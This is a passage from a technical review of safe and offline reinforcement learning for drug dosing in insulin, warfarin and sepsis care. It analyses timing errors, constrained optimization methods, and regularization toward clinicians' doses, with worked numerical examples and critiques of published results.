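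The size of the effect may also differ in hospitals. The simulated clinician's intervals were random, whereas real clinicians return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The policy received only glucose, the infusion rate, the time of day and recent carbohydrates, but a hospital policy has dozens of other measurements, some of which might make up for the lost detail. The six test patients are also a small sample, however many times each policy treated them. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, especially since a navigation game with no physiology gave very similar results.

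### Why interpolated data also fail

Interpolation avoids averaging, so it does not invert cause and effect. The estimates from interpolated records were fairly accurate, but the policies trained on those records were worse than those trained on the original timings.

Interpolated data can mislead a dosing policy by making a dose look easy to correct. A policy might set insulin at 0.1 units a minute, which delivers 1 unit if the next decision comes ten minutes later. If the next decision comes after two hours, the patient gets 12 units. The rate was reasonable for the schedule in the training data but could be fatal on the real one.

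This cannot be the whole explanation, because the policies also did worse than expected when they really could decide every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that mistakes accumulate. If each decision has a 1 percent chance of taking the patient into a state unlike any in the records, the risk over two hours is 1 percent with a single decision, but 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 percent with a decision every ten minutes. The policy is also more likely to make another mistake once the patient is in an unfamiliar state.

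Interpolation can also teach a policy to do nothing. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, studied warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes by slowing blood clotting. Doctors adjust the dose to keep a clotting measure called the INR between 2 and 3. In the records of 28,444 trial patients, visits were one day to three months apart, with a mean gap of 23 days.

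When the researchers filled these gaps with daily values, the trained policy mostly kept the current dose. Even if doctors had changed the dose at every visit, about 22 of every 23 daily entries would have shown no change, so a policy that never changed a dose would match the data about 96 percent of the time. An algorithm that used the real gaps chose increases and decreases much as clinicians did, with a slight preference for increases.

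### Shorter windows for sepsis

Sun and Tang (2025) report in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that nearly all sepsis studies use the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, and the clinicians' average reward was 94.09.

Each policy could choose only treatments that clinicians were reasonably likely to give. Sun and Tang estimated that likelihood in two ways, either from the most similar patients in the records or with a neural network. The table shows the policies' estimated values when tested on one-hour data:

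| Policy's time step | Likelihood from similar patients | Likelihood from a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 95.7 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 93.8 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 90.6 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 96.4 |

The four-hour policy has the highest value in one column and the lowest in the other. Sun and Tang favor steps of one or two hours with the similar-patient method because those policies were the most stable across all their tests. They regard the 97.6 as unreliable because, after weighting, it was based on the equivalent of about 26 patients. Even the better-supported estimates in that column were based on the equivalent of fewer than 50 patients, from a test set of more than 2,700 stays, and their confidence intervals overlap.

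Separate policies were selected for tests on four-hour data. With the similar-patient method, all four time steps gave nearly identical values, from 94.4 to 94.9. However, the test removed the main advantage of a shorter step. Four-hour data contain only one state per window, so a one-hour policy could make only one decision and had to repeat it for the remaining three hours. The similar values therefore do not show that the time step is unimportant.

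The study supports shorter steps only weakly. All the policies learned from data that paired doses with measurements from the previous window, and such data can contain inversions. The researchers also evaluated the policies on binned records, a kind of test that gave far too optimistic results in the simulated insulin trial. Still, the comparison shows that the choice of window, which has no medical basis, can change both a policy's doses and its apparent value.

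### Keeping the natural intervals

Researchers can avoid windows altogether by leaving each decision at its recorded time and telling the program how long the dose lasted. The mathematical framework for this is the semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. If a dose stays in place for k steps of the clock, its Q-value satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

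The program adds up the rewards for the whole period and discounts the value of the next state according to the time that has actually passed. When k = 1 at every decision, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

Suppose that every ten minutes gives a reward of −5, γ is 0.99 for each ten-minute step, and the next state is worth −100. A dose that lasts one hour has a value of −29.3 − 94.1 = −123.4, and one that lasts two hours has a value of −56.8 − 88.6 = −145.4. A program that treated each decision as a single step would give both doses a value of −5 − 99 = −104, leaving out the extra hour of poor control.

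Fatemi and colleagues showed this effect in a small grid game in which some moves covered more squares than others. Ordinary algorithms counted every move as one step, so they misjudged how long each route took and accepted a penalty to reach the goal in fewer moves. The semi-Markov versions found the best route. For warfarin, the researchers also tried a simpler fix, adding elapsed time to the state, but training hardly converged because too few patients had similar histories and time gaps.

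With accurate time stamps, this approach avoids both timing errors, because the program can use every reading up to the moment of the dose, including the one that prompted it, and none from afterwards. However, the formula needs the rewards between decisions, when there may be no measurements. Fatemi and colleagues assumed that INR changes in a straight line from one visit to the next. If it is 2.5 at both visits, the formula gives the full reward, even if INR rose to 5 in between and put the patient at risk of bleeding.

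The policy still has no control over when its next decision comes. It learns from the intervals in the records, so its doses could be unsafe in a ward that checks patients half as often. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that choose both a dose and how long to keep it, using simulated sepsis patients built from hospital records. For policies trained on the whole population, choosing the interval lowered the average SOFA score from 7.96 to 7.45, which means less organ failure. For policies trained on groups of similar patients, the score hardly changed, and the share of time with lactate at a safe level fell from 91.5 to 88.4 percent. Each policy was trained only once and patients differed widely, so these results do not show whether flexible timing is safer.

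A longer interval also gives an unsafe dose more time to act. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) points out that existing methods for learning treatment in continuous time do not explicitly guarantee safety between interventions.

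## Safety limits imposed during training, and what happens with new patients

Even with accurate records, a program can still choose a dangerous dose if the reward favors it. A more direct remedy is to limit harm during training, so that the program has to find good doses within the limit. Researchers have several ways to do this, and most work reasonably well on the virtual patient used in training but less well on other patients.

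### The Lagrangian method

Most of these methods start from the constrained Markov decision process, which limits an average. Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π, and C(π) its average total safety cost, such as the number of five-minute steps a day with glucose below 54 mg/dL. The program has to

maximize J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

For the 1 percent target, the limit d is 2.88 steps a day. Training algorithms normally maximize a single number, so the Lagrangian method combines the two:

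L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · [ C(π) − d ]

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the number of reward points that the program loses for each unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of breaking the limit. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Change the policy slightly to increase L.
3. Change the multiplier: λ ← max( 0, λ + α · [ C(π) − d ] )

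The step size α controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. When the policy breaks the limit, λ rises and low glucose is penalized more heavily. When the policy stays under the limit, λ falls and the program can dose more aggressively. λ cannot fall below zero, so the program is never rewarded for harm.

A fixed penalty would be simpler, but the right size is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of violation, the robot violated the limit heavily. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Festor and colleagues found their 30-point penalty for sepsis by trial and error, whereas the Lagrangian method searches for the penalty automatically.

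The search can overshoot, however. Suppose that λ starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the policy responds to each change with some delay:

| Round | Steps below 54 mg/dL per day | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.62 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.18 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.24 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.80 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.36 |
| 7 | 5 | 4.42 |

By round 4 the policy meets the limit, but the multiplier λ is still near its peak, so the policy keeps cutting insulin and glucose runs high. By round 7, λ has fallen so far that the policy breaks the limit again. λ is a running sum of past violations, like the integral term of a PID controller. The problem is much like insulin stacking, because λ keeps growing before its earlier increases have taken full effect.

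Only the policy at the end of training is supposed to meet the limit. In the robot tests, the Lagrangian version stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run. It then exceeded the limit because the multiplier could not increase fast enough. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks, but it could also greatly reduce the reward. A dosing program might cause a similar surge in low glucose when it learns that large doses before meals improve its reward.

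In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced the swings by adding the other two PID terms to the multiplier's update, but these terms also need tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested this version on a task with several limits at once and found stable behavior only in a narrow range of settings. A dosing controller would probably need several limits, at least for low glucose, high glucose and total insulin.

A single multiplier also gives the penalty the same weight in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to give each state its own multiplier, which comes closer to enforcing a limit at every step. The network can make the swings worse, partly because it may spread a high penalty from dangerous states to safe ones nearby. To counter this, the paper adds a penalty that responds immediately to a violation.

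### Trust regions and CPO

A program that learns in a real patient needs every version of its policy to be safe. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) for this purpose. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the largest estimated gain in reward that also meets two conditions:

C(current policy) + estimated change in cost ≤ d

average difference between the new and current policies ≤ δ

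The second condition defines the trust region. CPO estimates rewards and costs from data collected under the current policy, and these estimates are reliable only for policies that dose similarly. If no policy in the region seems to meet the limit, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how badly one update can break the limit:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

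Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing one dose with the new policy instead of the current one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term is 1,400ε. If ε is only a tenth of a low reading, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. But at that discount factor, the total cost cannot be more than 100 even if glucose is low at every step forever, so the bound guarantees nothing. Insulin control needs a discount factor close to 1, where the bound is weakest.

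Experiments are therefore a better way to judge CPO. On the simulated robots, it kept the cost close to the limit through most of training, while the Lagrangian version had spikes. The researchers also improved safety by adding the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) is less favorable, reporting that CPO tends to swing around the limit and overshoot it by a large amount, because the cost estimates are noisy and the limit doesn't affect an update until the policy is close to it. Noise would be a particular problem for severe hypoglycemia, because a fairly good policy causes it too rarely for a precise estimate.

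### Barrier and Lyapunov conditions for insulin

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Lagrangian method and an actor-critic method to insulin dosing. The actor-critic method includes barrier and Lyapunov conditions in its updates to make the policy safe at each step as well as on average.

A barrier condition limits how quickly the patient can approach a dangerous value. For a floor of 70 mg/dL, a simple version is

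next glucose − 70 ≥ (1 − η) × (current glucose − 70)

With η = 0.1, the condition allows glucose to fall from 120 to 115 by the next reading, but from 80 only to 79. If the condition holds at every step, glucose never goes below 70. A Lyapunov condition requires a measure of distance from the target, such as (glucose − 110)², to keep shrinking. It is meant to stop glucose from swinging back and forth within the safe range.

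Barrier and Lyapunov conditions are both difficult to apply to insulin. Insulin acts with a delay, so doses of 1 unit and 10 units lead to nearly the same reading five minutes later, and a barrier condition on the next reading alone would accept either. By the time glucose is falling too fast, no dose of insulin can satisfy the condition. The barrier therefore has to include the insulin that is still active, or a forecast of the lowest glucose over the next few hours. The Lyapunov condition may also be impossible to meet for a while after a meal.

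In simulations with random meal times and sizes, Baldisseri and colleagues report more time in the target glucose range and fewer hypoglycemic events than with a standard clinical protocol or an unconstrained program. They say the barrier version ensures safety at each step, but this depends on how well the network has learned the barrier conditions, which training can enforce only in the states it samples.

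### Limits inferred from clinicians' records

All of these methods need somebody to define the safety cost, which is hard in sepsis. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) try to infer it from clinicians' behavior. Their program, the Constraint Transformer, uses sepsis records from MIMIC-III.

A first model learns to imitate the clinicians' doses and to predict how patients respond. The researchers then set its target total reward unrealistically high, which leads it to generate treatments that they assume to be unsafe. A second network uses the patient's history and current state to learn to assign a low cost to the real treatments and a high cost to the generated ones. A constrained learning algorithm then trains a policy with this cost.

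Fang and colleagues counted vasopressor doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min ("too high") and changes of more than 0.75 between two decisions ("sudden change"). DDPG in the table is an actor-critic method without a safety limit.

| | Clinicians | DDPG | Policy with hand-written cost | Policy with inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Sudden change | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |
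| Highest dose | Not reported | Not reported | 0 | 0.11 |

These two measures detect only overtreatment. The policy with the hand-written cost function scored perfectly by never giving the drug. The policy with the inferred cost function gave the drug, but its highest dose was near the bottom of the range the paper calls typical (0.1 to 0.2), and some patients in severe shock need far more. A fixed cap on the dose and its rate of change would have produced the same zeros.

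The evidence that this policy is good for patients is weak. Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, and ranked them by how closely their real doses matched the policy's. For vasopressors, 65.2 percent of the closer half had survived, compared with 51.5 percent when the same test was applied to DDPG. But the figure was 59.9 percent for a policy that never gave a vasopressor. A policy of small doses matches the healthier patients, a problem Gottesman and colleagues also found with the AI Clinician.

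Other results conflict. The policy with the inferred cost ranked first of ten on one standard estimate of value and last on another. Its typical error against clinicians' vasopressor doses was 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy of giving no drug. If its highest dose was really 0.11, its error could be at most 0.32 + 0.11 = 0.43, so the dose and error figures must use different scales or come from different versions of the policy.

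The inferred cost rose with mortality, lactate and organ failure, which the researchers take as a sign that it reflects bad decisions. It may instead reflect how sick the patients were, in which case it would penalize a policy whenever the patient was in shock, whatever dose the policy chose.

### Testing a policy before keeping it

Another approach is to let the program learn freely but reject any update that makes treatment less safe. Safe Rollback Policy Optimization, the modified PPO in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning-based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, does this by using time in range to judge each update. The check comes after the new policy has controlled glucose, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a patient. Time in range is also an imperfect test because it can improve even when low glucose becomes more common. If an update reduced time above 180 mg/dL by 3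 percentage points and increased time below 70 mg/dL by 2, time in range would rise by 1 point and the program would keep the update.

Seldonian algorithms run the test before anyone receives the new treatment. They divide the existing data in two, use one part to find a promising policy and the other to calculate a pessimistic estimate of its safety. If that estimate misses the limit, the algorithm returns no policy and the patient stays on the current treatment. A simple form of the test is

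average safety score − 1.65 × s / √n ≥ required score

where n is the number of days in the test data and s is the standard deviation of the daily scores. The 1.65 gives about 95 percent confidence.

A tutorial, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, applies the method to a calculator for mealtime insulin. The dose is

carbohydrate / CR + (glucose − target) / CF

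CR is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is how far one unit lowers glucose. A physician proposes a range of 5 to 15 for CR and 15 to 25 for CF. The algorithm searches for a smaller range within it that controls glucose better, and releases that range only if, with 95 percent confidence, low glucose will be no worse than under the physician's range.

In 100 trials at each of several data sizes, the algorithm never released a range that broke the limit. A version without the safety test sometimes did, even with 100 days of data. But the algorithm with the test needed about 15 days of data to release any range, and about 1,000 days to release one in every trial.

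A patient can wait years for a modest improvement. Suppose that the required score is −5.4, the new range averages −5.0, and daily scores have a standard deviation of 3. The test then needs 153 days of data. If only a third of the recorded days used settings inside the new range, it needs 459 days. Setting aside half the data for choosing the range brings the total to 918 days, or about two and a half years.

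The Seldonian Toolkit example also judges safety relative to the physician's range of settings. Some settings in that range took the virtual patient's glucose below 36 mg/dL, so a new range could pass and still be dangerous. The tutorial uses one virtual adult, chosen because their glucose was fairly steady. Many of the other virtual patients reached extreme values within hours under every reasonable setting.

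### Eight algorithms on new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well policies keep to their training limits in other patients. They extended the UVA/Padova equations to cover type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. For each combination of diabetes setting and age group, they trained eight algorithms on patient 01 and tested the policies on patients 02 to 10 without further training. They repeated each training run with three random seeds.

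The policies recommended meals and mealtime or correction doses of insulin, while the simulator set the background insulin. Each policy trained for 5 million five-minute steps, or more than 47 simulated years with the same virtual patient. The simulator's own safety rules blocked a dose when glucose was below 70 mg/dL or less than an hour had passed since the last dose, and they allowed at most eight doses a day.

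The table gives averages over all settings and age groups. The risk index rises when glucose is too low or too high.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 → 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 → 6.3 |
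| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 → 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 → 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 → 20.0 |

PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO use Lagrange multipliers, and the other algorithms use trust regions, projections or related updates. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) describes PCPO, which updates the policy to improve the reward and then moves to the closest policy that meets the limit. PCPO did badly even on the training patient, so its result can't show how well training transfers to new patients.

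CPO's loss is about two and a half hours a day. All seven working algorithms still exceeded the consensus target of 70 percent of time in range, but that makes the results look better than they are. In every setting, these algorithms had more hypoglycemic than hyperglycemic events on new patients, often by a wide margin. The policies mostly erred toward giving too much insulin, which is more dangerous than giving too little.

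The size of the loss is uncertain. Kwon and colleagues' detailed results for each setting put CPO at about 80 percent on new patients, not 76.7 percent, and they do not explain the difference. The loss would be about 7 points based on the detailed results.

### Is training on one patient to blame?

Training a policy on only one patient doesn't teach it that patients differ. In the insulin stacking example, one unit lowered glucose by 50 mg/dL, so the right correction at 250 was 2.8 units. The same dose would lower glucose from 250 to 26 in a patient whose glucose falls by 80 per unit, and only to 180 in one whose glucose falls by 25. The benchmark scales doses to each patient's maximum, which corrects for some of this difference but probably not all.

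Differences between the patients must account for most of the gap. Training episodes lasted one day and tests lasted seven, but the longer tests don't explain the gap, because Kwon and colleagues also tested the training patient over seven days.

However, those differences could make the policy transfer poorly or make the new patients harder to control. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because it has no policies trained on patients 02 to 10. If a policy trained on one of these patients also reached only 77 percent, that patient's result would not be a failure of transfer. The seven algorithms agree, but they all trained on the same patient in each group, so they would all show a loss if patient 01 happened to be easy.

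The benchmark does not include training on varied patients, which is the obvious next experiment. It would probably help, but how much depends on what the policy can observe. These policies receive 14 numbers, including current glucose, its trend, active insulin and upcoming meals, but they don't receive the patient's insulin sensitivity or a history long enough to estimate it. Without that information, a policy's doses would be a compromise, too strong for some patients and too weak for others. With several days of history, it could estimate how strongly insulin affects each patient and adjust the dose.

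In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Basu, Kondrup and colleagues argue against training on a population average. They grouped virtual patients by their response to a small dose of insulin. A glucose model taken from one adult helped a program learn much faster for another adult in the same group, but did little for an adult in a different group. Policies transferred without further training did well at first, then fell behind policies trained on the new patient.

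These results support matching patients, though they cover only a few pairs, with three seeds each. Even the best policy kept the matched adult between 70 and 200 mg/dL for an average of just under seven hours before the run ended, compared with three and a half hours for PID. Fox and colleagues found that further training on the new patient can also make a policy less safe.

With varied training, the limit would also become an average over patients, which a program can meet while treating one of them badly.

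### What a limit met in training promises

A policy that meets its limit keeps the average cost, as the designers defined it, below a chosen total under the conditions of training. This can be a weaker promise than it sounds. In the benchmark of Kwon and colleagues, the limit is a total cost of 100 for a one-day episode. For a steady glucose between 54 and 70 mg/dL, their formula gives a cost per step of

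0.35 × 3 × (70 − glucose) / 20

A policy could meet the limit even if it kept a patient hypoglycemic at 64 mg/dL all day, because the cost would be 0.315 per step, or about 91 over 288 steps. A steady 229 mg/dL would also meet the limit, with a total cost of about 99. The good results on the training patients are therefore due in large part to the reward, which separately favors healthy glucose.

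The safety limit is not guaranteed to hold for a new patient, because the multiplier that sets the penalty for hypoglycemia stops changing when training ends. If the finished policy causes more hypoglycemia in that patient, the penalty stays the same. Continued training would let the multiplier adjust again, but it would rise only after the patient had had the low readings. A Seldonian test on the patient's own records avoids this, but it requires months or years of conventional treatment while the data accumulate.

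## Keeping the policy close to clinicians' doses

Regularization pulls the learned policy toward a trusted source of doses, which in offline learning is usually the clinicians' recorded decisions. It is broader than a safety limit, which covers only the harms its designers thought of. Q-values are more reliable for doses that appear many times in the records, so a policy that stays near common doses is less likely to choose one whose Q-value is wrongly high.

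### One state and five doses

Suppose a hospital's records contain 100 insulin decisions at a glucose of 200 mg/dL. The last three columns show how a program would score each dose under three well-known regularization methods.

| Dose (units) | Times given | Estimated Q-value | True value | TD3+BC | Conservative Q-learning | Batch-constrained learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −200 | −200 | −242 | −200 | −200 |
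| 1 | 50 | −170 | −170 | −185 | −164 | −170 |
| 2 | 25 | −140 | −140 | −169 | −138 | −140 |
| 3 | 4 | −110 | −180 | −192 | −150 | Banned |
| 5 | 1 | −50 | −10,000 | −358 | −240 | Banned |

The estimates for 3 and 5 units come from only five patients, who happened to eat soon after the dose. Without regularization, the program picks 5 units, which has the highest estimate and could kill the next patient. The best dose is 2 units, although clinicians gave 1 unit twice as often. All three methods lead the program to choose 2 units, but in different ways.

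### TD3+BC: a penalty for departing from the recorded dose

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added one term to the actor-critic algorithm TD3. BC stands for behavior cloning, which means imitating recorded decisions. The policy π learns to maximize the average, over all the records, of

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here a is the dose the patient received. The first term rewards doses with high Q-values, and the second penalizes the squared distance from the recorded dose. A small λ gives the Q-values little weight, so the policy mostly imitates the recorded doses.

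The table uses λ = 0.05, so dividing the formula by λ gives a penalty of 20 points times the squared distance. The squared distance between 5 units and the 100 recorded doses averages 15.4, which gives a 5-unit dose a penalty of 308 points. The penalty for a 2-unit dose is only 29 points.

The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, so Fujimoto and Gu set it to 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values. On simulated robots, constants of 2 and 3 worked just as well, but results on some tasks got worse at 1, which is closer to imitation, and at 4, which gives the Q-values more weight.

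When clinicians follow two different practices, a penalty on squared distance can favor a dose that none of them gave. Suppose they gave no insulin to patients who were about to exercise and 4 units to an equal number who were about to eat. If the state does not include these plans, the average squared distance is 8 for either recorded dose but only 4 for a dose of 2 units. The penalty is therefore smallest for 2 units, which suits neither group.

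### Conservative Q-learning: lower values for unrecorded doses

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the critic instead. Ordinary training reduces the gap between each Q-value and its Bellman target. Conservative Q-learning also tries to reduce

α · [ average Q-value of doses the program considers − average Q-value of recorded doses ]

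This lowers the values of doses that the program considers more often than clinicians gave them, and raises the values of common ones. If the Q-values are in a simple table, setting the derivative of the combined objective to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · ( μ(a) / β(a) − 1 )

where μ(a) is how often the program considers the dose and β(a) is its share of the records. In the example, α is 10 and the program considers all five doses equally often, so μ is 0.2. The value of 5 units falls by 10 × (0.2/0.01 − 1) = 190 points, while the value of 1 unit rises by 6. In practice, the program usually considers doses with high Q-values more often, so the largest reductions fall on the doses it was most likely to choose.

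Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the average Q-value of the policy's doses in each state is no higher than their true average value. α must be larger when records are scarce. The method can still overestimate the value of individual doses, especially common ones. An earlier version, without the term that raises the Q-values of common doses, gives a lower bound for every dose but underestimates more.

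With α at 10, the example does not meet the condition in the proof. The value of the 5-unit dose has been lowered to −240, which is still thousands of points too high. The program avoids that dose only because another one now scores better.

### Batch-constrained learning: a ban on rare doses

Batch-constrained learning leaves the Q-values of common doses alone and excludes rare doses from the choice. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced a version for a fixed list of doses. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* sets it out, the program first estimates how likely clinicians were to give each dose, then allows a dose only if

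β(a) ≥ τ · β(most common dose)

With τ = 0.3, a dose needs at least 15 of the 100 records, because the most common dose has 50. This excludes 3 and 5 units. The maximum in the Bellman update also leaves out excluded doses, so an excluded dose in the next state cannot inflate the value of the current state. At τ = 0, the method becomes ordinary Q-learning, and at τ = 1 it copies the most common dose.

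This relative threshold is much stricter than the AI Clinician's minimum of five cases. The rare fluid and vasopressor combination that Ji and colleagues found had six cases. With τ at 0.3, it would have needed 49, so the relative threshold would have excluded it.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), which introduced batch-constrained Q-learning, proves that the method does at least as well as the behavior policy from any recorded state. But the proof applies to deterministic problems, in which the same dose in the same state always has the same result, and this is not true of patients. The ban also rules out any better dose that clinicians did not use, however many records the program has.

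### How strong should the pull be?

All three methods have a setting for the strength of the pull. In the example, changing it leads to very different doses:

| Pull | TD3+BC | Conservative Q-learning | Batch-constrained learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | λ = 0.5: 5 units | α = 2: 5 units | τ = 0.01: 5 units |
| Moderate | λ = 0.05: 2 units | α = 10: 2 units | τ = 0.3: 2 units |
| Strong | λ = 0.01: 1 unit | α = 100: 1 unit | τ = 0.6: 1 unit |

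If the pull toward the clinicians' doses is weak, the program bases its dose on an estimate from one patient who happened to do well. A strong pull makes it give too little insulin, as the clinicians did, and it scores 30 points lower than it would with the best dose. The strong pull is still safer here, but only because the clinicians' mistake was mild.

The true values are unknown in a hospital, so developers cannot use them to find the moderate setting. They could try several strengths on patients, but offline learning is meant to avoid this. They could also estimate the results from old records, but those estimates can be badly wrong.

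Fujimoto and Gu found that policies trained offline, including their own, performed very unevenly from one test run to the next, even when their average score was good. Policies trained online with the same base algorithm were much steadier. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies met states missing from the data, and they describe the problem as unsolved.

### A test on 30 virtual patients

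*Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2023) compared the three methods on 10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults in the UVA/Padova simulator. The recorded doses came from a PID controller instead of clinicians. The researchers tuned the controller to each patient and added random noise to vary the recorded doses.

Each program learned from 208 days of one patient's records. It set the background insulin every three minutes, and a standard formula calculated the mealtime doses. The researchers kept each method's original settings, because tuning them would have required trials on the patient.

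| Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Runs ending below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Batch-constrained learning | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Online learning (SAC) | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3+BC increased time in the healthy glucose range by 3.7 percentage points over PID, or about 53 minutes a day, with slightly less hypoglycemia. Batch-constrained learning increased it by about as much but more than doubled the time below 70 mg/dL. Conservative Q-learning nearly eliminated low glucose but left patients above 180 mg/dL for almost 44 percent of the time. Adults were the only group to reach the target of 70 percent time in range, which they did with TD3+BC and with batch-constrained learning.

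Some of the gain over PID probably came from an estimate of how much recently eaten carbohydrate was still active, which the learned policies received and the PID controller did not. The comparison also puts online learning at a disadvantage, because the researchers tested the final version of that policy instead of its best one. The absence of failures is encouraging, but each method had only 270 ten-day runs. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.1 percent.

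Emerson and colleagues also tested TD3+BC under worse conditions. When patients overestimated their carbohydrates by an average of 40 percent, and so took too much mealtime insulin, they spent about 0.6 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL with TD3+BC than with PID. TD3+BC could compensate by cutting the background insulin. When mealtimes varied with a standard deviation of up to an hour, time in range was at least 3.7 percentage points higher with TD3+BC. The researchers did not test missed meals.

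Missing sensor readings reduced performance more. Gaps of up to half an hour, once or twice a day, lowered TD3+BC's time in range by as much as 7.3 points, although it still outperformed PID. The researchers had filled the gaps with the target glucose value, so the policy could not distinguish a lost signal from a reading at the target. If glucose were falling during a gap, the policy would dose as if glucose were still at the target.

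The quality of the recorded doses mattered most. Emerson and colleagues also trained TD3+BC on records from a badly tuned PID controller, whose settings ranked 20th in their search. The learned policy spent 3.9 percentage points more time in range than that controller and 4.7 points less time below 70. But compared with a policy trained on the best controller's records, it spent 13.2 points less time in range and 8.1 points more below 70. Its time below 70 was therefore still about 8 percent, twice the consensus limit.

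### When ordinary doses lead to an unfamiliar state

A policy that chooses a common dose at every step can still bring a patient to a state that few or no recorded patients reached. Suppose clinicians gave 250, 500 or 1,000 mL of fluid in each four-hour window, each a third of the time and independently of earlier doses. A policy that always chose 1,000 mL would never give an unusual dose, but only about one recorded patient in 729 would have received that dose in all six windows of a day. By the end of the day, the policy would be choosing doses for a patient who had received more fluid than almost anyone in its training data.

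Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, restrict the states as well as the doses. Their method includes a guardian, a classifier that checks how many recorded combinations of state and dose lie close to a new one. If too few do, the guardian marks the new combination as unfamiliar. The policy then has to satisfy

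E[ g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + … ] ≤ limit

where g is 1 at every unfamiliar step and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as a limit on safety costs, so the researchers could use CPO to train the policy. They added separate limits for two signs of danger, blood oxygen saturation below 92 percent and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram an hour.

The researchers tested the method on 18,923 intensive care stays by patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III. To predict what would happen under a new policy, they built a model that finds similar patients in the records and uses what happened to them next.

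| Policy | Doses close to clinicians' | Average change in vasopressor dose per step | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 4.34 | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.18 | 4.86% |
| Same, with guardian | 90.9% | 3.13 | 5.53% |
| CPO | Almost none | 50.5 | Not available |
| CPO with guardian | 54.9% | 4.34 | 1.38% |

Conservative Q-learning drifted into states unlike those in the records, and adding the guardian largely stopped this. The guardian had a much greater effect on CPO, reducing the step-to-step changes in its vasopressor dose from almost 12 times the size of the clinicians' changes to the same size. This is good evidence that limiting how often a policy enters unfamiliar states can prevent erratic dosing.

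The mortality estimate is much less convincing. It implies that better doses of fluid and vasopressor would prevent 78 percent of deaths, an implausibly large effect for two treatments these patients were already receiving. Yan and colleagues trained and tested the policy in the same patient model, so the model's errors, including any caused by confounding in the records, affect both the policy and its test results.

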